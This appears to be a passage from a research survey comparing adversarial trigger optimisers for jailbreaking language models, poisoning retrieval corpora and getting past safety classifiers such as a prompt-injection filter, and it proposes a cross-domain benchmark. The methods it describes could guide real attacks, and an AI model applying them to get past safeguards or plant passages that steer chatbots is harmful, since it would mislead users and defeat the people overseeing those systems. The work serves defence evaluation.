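The rankings also seem to conflict on gradient-free search. RAL matches GCG on jailbreaks, but on random targets all four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free have average losses above 10. Much of this conflict comes from testing different algorithms, since those four include neither RAL nor QCG. Gradient-free methods also differ within the jailbreak benchmark, where random search finished behind RAL. Random search restarts when it stalls, while RAL keeps refining one trigger.

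The type of target probably also matters. Randomly chosen swaps often help when the target is an affirmative response, because many changes to a trigger can make such a response a little more likely. Random swaps are much less likely to produce a target sequence of random tokens, and one of the few reliable ways to make that sequence more likely is to put its tokens in the trigger.

Random sampling would rarely do this, by a rough calculation. Qwen-2.5 has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the target contains ten of them, so a random single-token swap inserts a target token about once in 15,000 tries. The compute cap allows about 286,000 evaluations, enough for about 19 such insertions in a whole run, and some would be in unhelpful positions. GCG shortlists 256 tokens at each of 15 positions, which makes 3,840 possible swaps, and draws 512 per step. If the gradient puts a useful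 swap on the shortlist, GCG will draw it about once every eight steps.

The difference in permitted tokens widens the gap. The jailbreak benchmark allows only ASCII text, which gives random search a smaller space to sample, while *Claudini* allows any token. But vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because random search did about equally well on Llama-2 and Llama-3, whose vocabularies differ in size by a factor of four.

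The original RAL experiments are consistent with this. On Llama-2-7B, Sitawarin and colleagues report an ASR of 26% for RAL and 48% for PAL within 25,000 queries, so the gradients from PAL's proxy model appear to help when queries are limited. The jailbreak benchmark allowed RAL about ten times as many evaluations, which gave random swaps more chances to succeed. Running RAL on random targets would show whether it can also match GCG when useful swaps are rare.

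### A newer comparison on transfer

*Breadth Beats Depth*, from September 2026, compares three existing attacks as baselines for its own method: GCG, GJO and the I-GCG that reuses triggers from easier requests. Each attack optimised one trigger on 20 requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 500 steps and 128 candidates. The paper then tested the triggers on 200 requests with Llama-2 and seven other models.

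| Attack | ASR on Llama-2 | Average ASR on the seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 52.7% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 59.1% |

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, I-GCG does worse than GCG on the model it was optimised on. In *Claudini*, MC-GCG, which comes from the same paper as I-GCG, beats GCG on Llama-2, with a loss of 3.56 against 4.15. These results don't necessarily conflict. MC-GCG is only I-GCG's search method, which can change several tokens at once, while the version in *Breadth Beats Depth* also changes the target response and the starting trigger. The scores also measure different things, because *Claudini* fits a trigger to a single random target and *Breadth Beats Depth* tests one trigger on many unseen requests.

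GJO's lead has a similar limitation. The method relaxes what the target response must contain, so its success may come from an easier objective rather than a stronger search.

Performance on models other than the source models varies too much for the averages to guide a choice. I-GCG's trigger scores 71.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 43.3% for GCG's, but 43.0% on Qwen2-7B, compared with 72.2% for GCG's. I-GCG's seven figures average 54.6%, but the paper's table gives 52.7%. Even without that discrepancy, three seeds on two source models would be weak evidence for ranking attacks.

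### Choosing an optimiser

The best choice depends on the access available and the kind of target.

| Access and target | Where to start | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary jailbreak target | PAL or MAC | GCG with fewer candidates per step might do as well |
| Gradients, target text the model finds very unlikely | Tuned I-GCG or tuned MAC | The ranking comes from random targets and small models |
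| Token-level input and the loss, but no gradients | RAL | Neither benchmark tests it on random targets |
| Text input and the loss only | Random search or QCG | Both do worse than RAL on jailbreaks |

In the last two rows, "the loss" means the service returns enough information to calculate a loss. When gradients are available, the agent-designed methods are another option, and their code is public. They have the best averages on random targets but did worse than tuned GCG on Llama-2.

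HotFlip, GBDA and PEZ do badly compared with GCG in every controlled comparison that includes them, so they are poor choices as the only attack in a test of a defence.

The ranking of optimisers changes between models, so running two quite different ones is safer than relying on one. In the random-target results, choosing the better of I-GCG-LSGM and ADC on each model gives an average loss of 2.83, compared with 3.23 for I-GCG-LSGM alone. This takes twice the compute, and a longer run of I-GCG-LSGM alone might achieve some of the same gain. But a longer run is unlikely to close a gap like the one on Gemma-2-2B, where ADC reaches a loss of 0.27 and I-GCG-LSGM reaches 2.15.

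Researchers compare image-classification defences using a standard attack, AutoAttack. *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (2026) points out that jailbreak evaluation has no equivalent yet. The two large rankings can't supply one, because each omits the other's leading methods. PAL has no result on random targets, and I-GCG-LSGM, TAO and the agent-designed methods have none in the jailbreak benchmark. Adding I-GCG-LSGM, TAO and v82 to that benchmark would take 540 runs and show whether methods that succeed at forcing random tokens also succeed on ordinary jailbreak targets.

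## Comparing optimisers on embedding models

Dense retrievers return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Search engines use them, as do chatbots that look up documents before answering. In *corpus poisoning*, an attacker adds a few passages to the collection being searched (the corpus) so that the retriever returns them for chosen queries. Editing a wiki or posting on a forum that the system indexes can be enough, and the attacker doesn't need to change the model or the existing passages.

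A planted passage usually consists of a fixed message followed by a trigger. The optimiser changes only the trigger, to move the whole passage's vector towards the average of the target queries' vectors. Aiming at the average works because, if $e$ is the passage's vector and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the queries' vectors, all of length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e \cdot q_i = e \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)$$

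The left side is the passage's average cosine similarity with the queries. The right side uses only the queries' average, which the attacker computes once. Optimising for 1,000 queries therefore takes no more compute per step than optimising for one, whereas the compute needed to optimise a jailbreak trigger grows with the number of instructions.

### A two-dimensional example

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the attack works. Suppose the embeddings of queries A, B and C point at 0°, 50° and 60°, so their average points at about 37°.

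| Planted passage | Direction | Cosine with A, B and C | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 120° | −0.50, 0.34, 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Message with trigger 1 | 55° | 0.57, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Message with trigger 2 | 37° | 0.80, 0.97, 0.92 | 1.00 |

The planted passage reaches the top ten for a query if its cosine is higher than that of the tenth-best genuine passage. If this threshold is 0.75 for every query, trigger 2 succeeds on all three queries and trigger 1 on two. In a larger corpus, more genuine passages match each query well, so the threshold rises. At 0.95, trigger 1 still succeeds on B and C, but trigger 2 succeeds only on B.

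Trigger 2 has the better loss in both cases because the loss doesn't depend on the corpus. An attacker who can plant two passages would do better to aim one at A and the other between B and C, which succeeds on all three queries at either threshold. Attacks with several passages usually cluster the queries with k-means and optimise one passage per cluster.

### From HotFlip to GASLITE

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang et al., 2023) introduced the attack. It succeeded on more than 50% of queries even against the more resistant retrievers, using up to 500 planted passages (less than 0.02% of the corpus). The same passages also worked in other corpora, such as financial documents and online forums.

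Later papers often call this poisoning attack HotFlip, which can be misleading because, unlike the plain HotFlip in the controlled benchmarks, it measures the effect of each shortlisted swap before choosing one. Plain HotFlip's poor results in those benchmarks are therefore not evidence about the poisoning attack.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) cut the time to generate a passage from four hours to 15 minutes. A comparison by running time could therefore have shown a sixteenfold difference between two versions of the same attack. The paper also found that the attack was weaker against newer retrievers and transferred poorly to models it had not been optimised on. When the attacker didn't know the queries, success depended on how many passages they planted.

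Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues propose optimising in the embedding space instead of swapping words, because that is where retrieval takes place. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, kept the token swaps and changed the search in three ways:

- GASLITE changes several positions per step, choosing the best measured swap at each one before moving to the next.
- It averages the gradient over random variants of the current trigger, each with one token changed, to make the estimate less dependent on a single point.
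- It runs a retokenisation check on its candidates.

Removing any one of these changes lowered the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

### GASLITE against earlier attacks

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on nine retrievers, using MSMARCO, a corpus of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They compared it with the message alone (no trigger), with "stuffing" (filling the trigger with sample queries), and with Zhong and colleagues' attack, run from its original code. Every trigger had 100 tokens, and all methods grouped queries the same way. Zhong and colleagues' attack could also read the corpus and the correct answers, which GASLITE could not.

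| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | appeared@10 for GASLITE | appeared@10 for the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine models | 27% to 100% |
| Half the queries about a concept | 10 | Average above 50% on six of nine models | GASLITE's is over 1.4 times as high |
| A broad sample of unrelated queries | 100 | 5% to 20% on most models | Below 6% |

The last two rows use held-out queries. The concept row averages over eight subjects, such as Harry Potter.

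With a known query, the older attack did worse than stuffing on three models. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this mainly to retokenisation, because many of the attack's optimised tokens changed once written as text. When they fed the optimised tokens directly to the model, GASLITE still led on concept queries, so retokenisation can't explain its whole advantage.

The known-query test is now too easy for ranking strong optimisers, since GASLITE always places first in the search results. The older attack also reached 100% on four of the nine models, although its average similarity to the query was lower than GASLITE's on all of them. A benchmark needs to use a harder task or compare the similarities themselves.

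Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared GASLITE with GCG and ARCA in a demonstration on one concept with a single planted passage. GASLITE reached a higher similarity in less time, and its passage appeared in the top ten for over 65% of held-out queries. This is evidence that the design can work well, but a test on one concept is not enough to rank the three optimisers in general.

In retrieval, unlike in jailbreaks, the best possible value of the loss is known, because the ideal passage vector points exactly at the average query. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted these ideal vectors directly into the retriever's index, without finding any text that produces them. GASLITE achieved most of the ideal vectors' appeared@10 on every model, so a better optimiser had limited room to improve on these concepts. However, the vector with the best loss does not necessarily have the highest appeared@10. In the two-dimensional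 example, trigger 2 matches the average exactly and still loses to trigger 1 at the higher threshold.

### Fourteen optimisers on four embedding models

Ben-Tov and Sharif later used their toolbox to build EmbOptBench, an embedding benchmark that compares a wider set of methods. It runs 14 optimisers on 96 tasks each, covering four embedding models, eight concepts and three seeds. Triggers are 30 tokens long, and all optimisers have the same FLOP cap on a given model, which allows roughly 350 GCG steps.

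| Optimiser | Mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|
| PAL | 2.31 |
| MAC | 2.48 |
| GCG | 3.14 |

The critical difference is 2.03, so these three don't differ significantly. An optimiser needs a mean rank of at least 4.34 to be significantly worse than PAL. As with jailbreaks, the test counts every seed as an independent task. Counting each model–concept pair once leaves 32 tasks and raises the critical difference to about 3.5.

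The rankings of optimisers by loss and by appeared@10 agree closely. Spearman's correlation is 0.96 on the queries used for optimisation and 0.95 on held-out ones, and an optimiser's two ranks typically differ by 1.1 and 1.3 places respectively. Loss should be a good proxy here because the retriever ranks passages by the same similarity that the optimiser increases, and no judge is needed. The two correlations are probably close because queries about one concept resemble each other, so the average of the half used for optimisation is also a good target for the held-out half. A broad mix of queries would be a harder test.

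McPAL, which combines PAL and MAC, looks more promising on embedding models than on jailbreaks, but its leads over PAL and MAC would probably not be significant under the stricter count, which averages over seeds and counts each pair of model and concept once. With 32 pairs, a sign test needs 23 wins for significance. If McPAL's estimated win rates stayed the same after averaging, it would have about 20 wins against PAL and 22 against MAC.

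### Do the rankings carry over?

The jailbreak and embedding rankings have a correlation of 0.94, which corresponds to a typical shift of 1.4 places, and Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that the ranking largely carries over. The top three optimisers are also the same in both benchmarks, which the correlation alone would not guarantee. They finish in the same order too, but this is weaker evidence because three equally good optimisers would do so by chance one time in six.

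Some of the agreement between the two domains may come from the settings, which Ben-Tov and Sharif kept from the jailbreak study. PAL's smaller batches again let it take the most steps, about 1,380 compared with 700 for MAC and 350 for GCG, and this difference could be enough to produce the same order.

The benchmarks also share code and a method of counting FLOPs, so a fault in one optimiser's implementation could lower its rank in both. The results support the narrower claim that an optimiser with good settings for jailbreaks is likely to do well on embedding models with the same settings. They don't show that the ranking would hold if each optimiser were tuned for each domain.

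GASLITE is the clearest reason for caution. It was designed for this task and beat GCG in its inventors' demonstration, but it is not in the top three in EmbOptBench. The two studies used considerably different settings. The last three rows of this table are calculated from those settings, counting each gradient computation as three forward passes.

| | GASLITE's original study | EmbOptBench |
|---|---|---|
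| Trigger length | 100 tokens | 30 tokens |
| Gradients averaged per step | 50 | 10 |
| Positions changed per step | 20 | 7 |
| Candidates per position | 128 | 256 |
| Cost per step, in forward passes | 2,710 | 1,820 |
| Steps for the compute of 350 GCG steps | 67 | 99 |
| Position updates in total | 1,330 | 690 |

With its original settings, GASLITE could update nearly twice as many positions for the same compute, which is about as many as PAL updates. Those settings may not suit a shorter trigger, since 20 positions are two thirds of a 30-token trigger but a fifth of a 100-token one. The longer trigger might also favour a method that changes many positions at once. Running GASLITE with both sets of settings at both trigger lengths would show how much of the conflict comes from tuning.

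### How did BEAST run?

BEAST's result has a different problem, which is that BEAST samples its tokens from the target model, and an embedding model doesn't predict next tokens. The toolbox's compatibility table therefore lists BEAST as unsupported with the similarity loss, but EmbOptBench still includes it among its 14 optimisers.

Ben-Tov and Sharif do not explain how they ran BEAST. They may have sampled tokens from a separate language model, which the toolbox supports. In that case BEAST would be very close to AdvDecoding, apart from how many partial triggers and extensions it tries. The label "BEAST" would then refer to different algorithms in the two benchmarks.

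This matters for anyone interested in beam search but hardly affects the overall correlation. If BEAST held the same place in both rankings, removing it would lower the correlation from 0.94 to about 0.93.

### What is different about retrieval

**Corpus size** affects appeared@10 but not the loss. Adding genuine passages can raise the threshold for the top ten but never lower it, so a given trigger's appeared@10 either stays the same or falls. The number of strong competing passages matters more than the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. A trigger can therefore have a much higher success rate in a small test corpus than in a large search engine.

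**The choice of concept** matters because a single passage can capture many queries about one subject, while varied queries spread over more of the embedding space. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted a broad mix of queries, a single passage did not reach the top ten for any held-out query. Comparisons should therefore use the same concepts for every optimiser, with the same split into optimisation and held-out queries.

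**The similarity measure** can change what the optimiser has to do, because some retrievers use the dot product, which depends on the length of the vectors as well as their alignment. In the earlier example, tripling the length of the vector for the passage with trigger 1 would raise its dot product with query A from 0.57 to 1.72, higher than that of a perfectly aligned vector of length 1. Contriever, a dot-product model common in earlier attack papers, is so vulnerable that one GASLITE passage reached the top ten for every held-out concept query. Testing on Contriever alone would therefore make it hard to distinguish good optimisers from excellent ones.

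**Filters and preprocessing** can stop a finished trigger from working. A corpus owner can scan passages for gibberish before indexing them, and this caught ordinary GASLITE passages. GASLITE variants that penalised unnatural text, or used only ten trigger tokens, kept most of their success. A benchmark without a filter doesn't reward readable text, so it may undervalue AdvDecoding, which was designed to produce it. Many systems also split documents into smaller pieces, which can separate the trigger from its message or mix the passage with other text. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by hiding ten existing GASLITE passages in the Harry Potter books and loading them into a chat application. At least one planted passage was among the three retrieved for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% for the message without triggers.

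Commercial embedding models usually accept only text and return only a vector, so random search, QCG and AdvDecoding are the only methods in the toolbox that can run directly against them. PAL's lead matters there only if triggers optimised on an open model transfer well.

Ben-Tov and Sharif show that an attack on a commercial model is feasible. They added ten passages about Harry Potter to MSMARCO's more than 8 million. They optimised the passages on 61 queries, using GASLITE against the open model E5 and random search against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of 62 held-out queries on both models.

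These results can't be used to compare GASLITE with random search, because the model and the optimiser changed together. The difference is also only two or three queries, and with 62 queries, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points. Ranking optimisers for commercial models would require running random search, QCG and AdvDecoding on the same model, with the same concepts and number of queries to the service.

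## Comparing optimisers on text classifiers

A text classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam". Companies use classifiers to filter email, moderate posts and screen messages to chatbots. Measuring an attack's success doesn't require a judge, but the result depends on the threshold at which the classifier blocks a message and on whether the original label is still correct for the altered text.

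### Class heads and written verdicts

Many classifiers have a *class head*, a final layer that produces one score per class. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, made their classifiers by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a class head. A single forward pass gives the scores.

A *generative safeguard* is a language model that reads a safety policy and a message, then writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. The optimiser minimises the token-forcing loss on a target response, so, as with jailbreaks, a low loss doesn't guarantee success.

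Class heads don't have this problem, because with two classes and a threshold of 50%, the decision changes exactly when the cross-entropy of the wanted class falls below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A generative safeguard is therefore closer to a jailbreak target than to a class-head classifier, and a ranking of optimisers on one kind of classifier may not hold on the other.

### Flip rate and margin

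Suppose a filter gives each message $x$ a score $s(x)$ for "prompt injection" and blocks it if the score is at least $\tau$. Its owner usually chooses $\tau$ to keep the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks, at an acceptable level. The *flip rate* of a trigger $t$ is the share of correctly blocked injections that get through once the attacker adds it:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\left|\{x : s(x) \ge \tau \text{ and } s(x \oplus t) < \tau\}\right|}{\left|\{x : s(x) \ge \tau\}\right|}$$

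Injections that the filter misses without a trigger don't count, because the optimiser didn't cause those misses. Howe and colleagues define ASR the same way.

The threshold can decide which optimiser wins, as in this invented example with four injections.

| Trigger | Scores for "injection" | Flip rate at $\tau = 0.5$ | Flip rate at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 | – | – |
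| From optimiser A | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 | 100% | 0% |
| From optimiser B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.05, 0.02 | 50% | 50% |

A comparison should therefore report flip rates at fixed false-positive rates, such as 1% and 5%. The researchers should set the thresholds on harmless messages without triggers, as the classifier's owner would before any attack. Measuring low false-positive rates takes many messages, since with 3,000 messages a rate of 1% means 30 false positives and a rate of 0.1% means only three.

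The *margin* is the classifier's raw score for the wanted class minus its highest raw score for any other class. It can distinguish between two triggers that have the same flip rate because both succeed on every input or both fail on every input. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, so margin and cross-entropy always rank triggers the same way on a single input.

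Average margin and average cross-entropy can rank triggers differently, and the spread of margins is more informative than their average. Suppose one trigger has margins of 9 and −1 on two inputs, and another has margins of 2 and 2. The first has the higher average margin, 4 against 2, but changes only one decision. The second changes both and has the lower average cross-entropy, 0.13 against 0.66.

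### Searching for synonyms under fixed constraints

Much of the older work on attacking text classifiers allows only changes that should preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. Otherwise, an attacker could get any spam email past a filter by deleting the advertisement, but the email would no longer be spam. These rules define the *search space*, the set of texts that the attack may produce, and looser rules make success easier for any search algorithm.

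In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticised papers for often changing the search space and the search algorithm at the same time. In one case, researchers claimed to beat an earlier genetic algorithm but had not applied the constraints that kept its output close in meaning to the original text.

To isolate the search, they used TextAttack, a toolkit that separates an attack's goal, permitted changes, constraints and search algorithm. They compared these methods:

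- **Greedy search** tries every permitted replacement at every position and keeps the best one.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best four or eight texts at each step.
- **Importance ranking** first orders the words by their effect on the classifier, then replaces them one at a time in that order.
- **A genetic algorithm** and **particle swarm optimisation (PSO)** each develop a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds.

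Each method ran in three search spaces, which used different sources of synonyms and required replacements to be the same part of speech. Automatic similarity scores also had to be at least 0.9. The targets were BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM (an older kind of network). Both classified Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and BERT also judged whether one sentence followed from another. The three search spaces and five pairs of model and task give 15 combinations, with 500 or 1,000 texts in each.

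The table shows ASR for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search algorithm | Word-embedding synonyms | HowNet synonyms | WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Importance ranking | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
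| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| PSO | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The search space matters more than the algorithm here. Greedy search gains 54 points when it takes synonyms from HowNet, a database of word meanings, instead of from word embeddings. Within a single search space, the best and worst algorithms in the table differ by 17 to 24 points.

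PSO's ASR averages only 1.2 points higher than beam search's across the 15 combinations, and PSO uses about six times as many queries. Nearly all of that difference in ASR comes from Yelp, which has the longest texts. On the other two datasets, it averages about 0.1 points. The genetic algorithm does even worse against beam search, using more queries in 11 combinations and reaching a higher ASR in only one.

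The best optimiser also depends on the query budget. On both sets of reviews, importance ranking does well with few queries, but greedy and beam search overtake it with more. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search or PSO otherwise.

They also compared the quality of the altered texts, using only originals that every algorithm had attacked successfully. On Yelp with word-embedding synonyms, beam search changed 3.2% of the words and PSO changed 6.6%. PSO's higher success rate therefore comes with more visible edits, which ASR alone does not measure.

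The query counts are averages per successful attack, so they apparently leave out the queries spent on failures. That favours an algorithm that succeeds only on easy texts. The study also predates GCG and covers word replacement, so its results don't show which trigger optimiser to use. Its design is still worth copying, because it varies the search algorithm and the search space separately.

### Gradient attacks on whole texts

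*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA as a way to rewrite a text without changing its meaning. Its loss combines a margin term, a fluency term and a term for similarity to the original, measured with BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The margin term stops decreasing once the wrong class is far enough ahead.

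On a news classifier based on BERT, GBDA cut accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack, a black-box method that replaces words. This 8-point difference doesn't isolate the value of gradient search, because the two methods differ in their search procedure, their access to gradients and the edits they permit. GBDA can also draw many texts from its final distribution and stop at the first one that the model misclassifies.

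GBDA optimises BERTScore, but Guo and colleagues report similarity from a different model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. This is worth copying because an optimiser can learn to exploit the similarity score in its own loss. People should still read a sample of the altered texts, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing an automatic score.

GBDA's poor results on jailbreaks are weak evidence about its performance on text classifiers, because in the jailbreak benchmark GBDA optimised a random trigger using only the token-forcing loss, without the fluency and similarity terms.

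Later comparisons with GBDA still had unequal conditions. *TextGrad* (2022) introduced another gradient-based attack and let it restart up to ten times after a failure, although most attacks needed at most one restart. The paper capped the query-based baselines at 2,000 queries and ran GBDA with its original default settings. These limits don't put the methods on a common scale of compute.

### One trigger for many inputs

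A spammer would rather find one trigger that works on every email than search for a new one each time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for such triggers on one part of each dataset and tested them on another. Adding three words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, which implies a flip rate of at least 66%. Adding one word cut accuracy to 46%, and adding ten cut it to 13%, so a fair comparison of optimisers has to use triggers of the same length.

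Averages over classes can hide large differences between them. In a second task, the classifiers labelled sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Adding one word lowered accuracy by about 90 points on pairs where the second sentence followed, but by 8 to 19 points on contradictions.

Added text can also change the correct answer. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their film-review triggers because adding praise to a negative review changes its meaning. In the sentence task, some of the most effective words were negations. These might change a careful reader's answer too, so some apparent errors may be correct.

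They also made some small comparisons of search methods:

- HotFlip's gradient estimate converged faster than taking a small gradient step and moving to the nearest real token.
- Measuring the loss of more candidates helped greatly.
- Beam search hardly helped on classifiers but helped substantially on question-answering models.

The last result is an early sign that the best search method can depend on the task, but these comparisons covered only a few settings and did not give the optimisers equal compute.

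The triggers were often odd combinations of words that a person would notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) developed more natural ones, but did not settle how best to balance naturalness against attack success.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a universal trigger against a modern class-head filter, Meta's prompt-injection detector Llama Prompt Guard 2. They used GCG to optimise one trigger on 50 injections, with a different small batch at each step. They evaluated it on 1,953 held-out injections and also used 2,997 benign messages. The trigger evaded the filter on the vast majority of unseen injections. GCG can therefore attack such a filter, but the test included no other optimiser to compare it with.

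It also illustrates why, for universal triggers, the number of independent searches matters more than the number of test inputs. Testing on 1,953 injections measures this trigger's success rate to within about 2 points, but another seed would produce a different trigger. Suppose success rates vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. One trigger tested on 4,000 injections then estimates the optimiser's average with a standard error of about 10 points. Twenty triggers, each tested on a different 200 injections, reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points if the true rate is 80%.

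After evading the filter, an attack must also get the model behind it to follow the injected instruction, and a string of gibberish could interfere with that. A complete test would measure both whether the text evades the filter and whether the model then follows the instruction.

### Robustness as attack compute grows

Howe and colleagues ran the largest study in this report of modern trigger attacks on class-head classifiers. They covered six tasks and models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and ran a separate search for each input. The attacks were GCG, BEAST and RandomToken, which tries new random triggers until one works or the budget runs out.

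Attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with compute for all three attacks. On one set of models trained to detect spam, GCG reached an ASR of 50% using about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain the model. After a small amount of adversarial training, GCG's ASR was below 10% at the same fraction of pretraining compute. Larger models were not reliably harder to attack unless they had safety training.

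The researchers chose different attack strengths for different tasks to keep ASR away from 0% and 100%. A comparison of optimisers needs the same precaution.

The researchers also checked that triggers did not change the correct label. Two tasks guaranteed this because their instructions were to ignore everything after a certain point, and the trigger came after that point. For the other tasks, they inspected a random sample by hand.

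The study's results don't support a ranking of the attacks, because their settings differ too much. GCG and RandomToken used ten tokens, while BEAST used 25. BEAST evaluated 49 candidates for each token, or about 1,200 in a complete attack, about as many as GCG evaluates in ten steps. Howe and colleagues call BEAST the weaker attack, but its small search could explain much of the difference. BEAST also had to sample its tokens from a separate small language model, as it would when attacking an embedding model.

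Adversarial training against triggers at the end of the text did not reliably protect any model against triggers at the start. An optimiser tested only with triggers at the end could therefore look weak against a classifier that is still easy to attack with triggers at the start.

### The comparison on a generative safeguard

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B writes its verdict, so it is this second kind of classifier. In *Claudini*'s test on it, the method with the lowest training loss had the lowest ASR. With $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per attack, the two agent-designed methods succeeded on 32 and 30 of the 40 held-out queries, compared with 19 for I-GCG, 16 for MAC and 12 for TAO. The lead of the best agent-designed method over I-GCG is probably real, since treating the results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 13 to 52 points for the difference. But only two queries separate the agent-designed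 methods from each other, and three separate I-GCG from MAC, so those differences could easily be chance.

The test used only harmful queries, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard wrongly blocks harmless ones. A safeguard that writes only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust, so researchers can measure its false-positive rate but can't set it to 1% to match another classifier. If the model's token probabilities are available, researchers could use the probability of each verdict as a score, although any reasoning the model writes before the verdict can change that score.

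### The missing ranking on class-head classifiers

None of the studies discussed here compares GCG, MAC, PAL and other recent optimisers on class-head classifiers with equal compute. Yoo and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but of older word-replacement methods. Howe and colleagues used modern attacks, but with unequal settings. Because the jailbreak and embedding rankings agree, PAL and MAC are reasonable first choices for classifiers, although none of these studies tests whether the rankings hold there.

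The software for such a test exists. Ben-Tov and Sharif list 15 optimiser configurations in their toolbox, and 14 of them can attack an open class-head classifier. The exception is beam search that samples from the target model.

The compute required is also manageable. For a classifier with 86 million parameters and inputs of 100 tokens, 500 GCG steps take about $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs. Averaging the loss over ten inputs at each step raises this to $4.4 \times 10^{16}$, about 15% of the cap for one run in the jailbreak benchmark.

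## Specifying a benchmark across the three domains

No comparison so far has run the same optimisers on jailbreaks, embedding models and classifiers under one set of rules. Ben-Tov and Sharif come closest, covering two of the three domains. They list more domains, hyperparameters tuned for each model and setting, and other measures of performance as remaining work. A benchmark that fills these gaps can start from their toolbox, TROPT, which already contains most of the code.

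### What TROPT provides

In TROPT, each component of a recipe declares in code what it needs or supplies. For example, an optimiser may need gradients, and a loss may need the probabilities of the target tokens. If the model can't supply them, the toolbox stops with an error. Each optimiser has its own file with the full search algorithm, while shared code handles templates, batching and loss calculations. This makes it easier to check that two methods differ only in their search.

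Ben-Tov and Sharif list 15 optimiser configurations, nine losses and five groups of models. Of the 675 possible combinations, 113 are valid, and their paper uses 33. The five groups are local and remote language models, local and remote embedding models, and local classifiers. None covers remote classifiers, so a benchmark would need a small wrapper that hides a local classifier's scores.

They also run leaderboards for jailbreak optimisers, jailbreak enhancements and embedding-model optimisers. Researchers can submit a method to be ranked against existing ones under the same settings. The paper describes no hidden tasks, and the triggers and results of earlier runs are public. Anyone can therefore develop an optimiser on the same tasks used to rank it, as happened with McPAL.

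### Tasks and models

The benchmark needs a comparable unit of work in each domain.

| | Jailbreaks | Embedding models | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | A harmful instruction with a target response | A concept with at least 40 queries | Ten messages that the filter blocks |
| Example of a public model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | E5-base-v2 | Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
| Loss | Token-forcing loss | Negative cosine similarity to the average of half the queries | Average cross-entropy of the "benign" class |
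| Success check | ASR for the best trigger of each run | appeared@10 on the other half of the queries | Flip rate on 200 other blocked messages |

Each domain has 60 tasks. Ten are public, for development and tuning, and the other 50 decide the ranking, so each optimiser is ranked on 50 independent searches in each domain. A classifier task contains ten messages because a trigger that works on only one is of little use to a spammer.

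A minimal version of the benchmark has two models per domain and a full version has four. At least one model in each domain stays secret until a scoring round closes. The organisers should try GCG on each model first and drop any on which it always succeeds or always fails. They should also avoid models hardened against one of the competing optimisers. Generative safeguards need a separate table, because they behave more like jailbreak targets than classifiers with a classification head.

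The embedding tasks should all use the same large corpus. In EmbOptBench, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculate appeared@10 within a separate corpus for each concept. These corpora range from 548 to 32,588 passages, so success rates are not directly comparable across concepts.

### Access tracks

An optimiser that uses gradients should not compete for the same title as one that sees only replies. The benchmark therefore has three tracks.

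| Track | Jailbreaks | Embedding models | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights, gradients and loss | Weights, gradients and vector | Weights, gradients and class probabilities |
| Scores | Token IDs in, loss out | Token IDs in, vector out | Token IDs in, class probabilities out |
| Text only | Text in, reply out | Text in, vector out | Text in, label out |

Restricting access hinders an attacker more in some domains than in others. On the text-only track, an embedding service still returns enough to calculate the exact loss, but a classifier that returns only a label gives far less information. If the optimiser tests each trigger on ten messages, it can count how many get through, but most early triggers will score zero, so it can't tell which of them are better.

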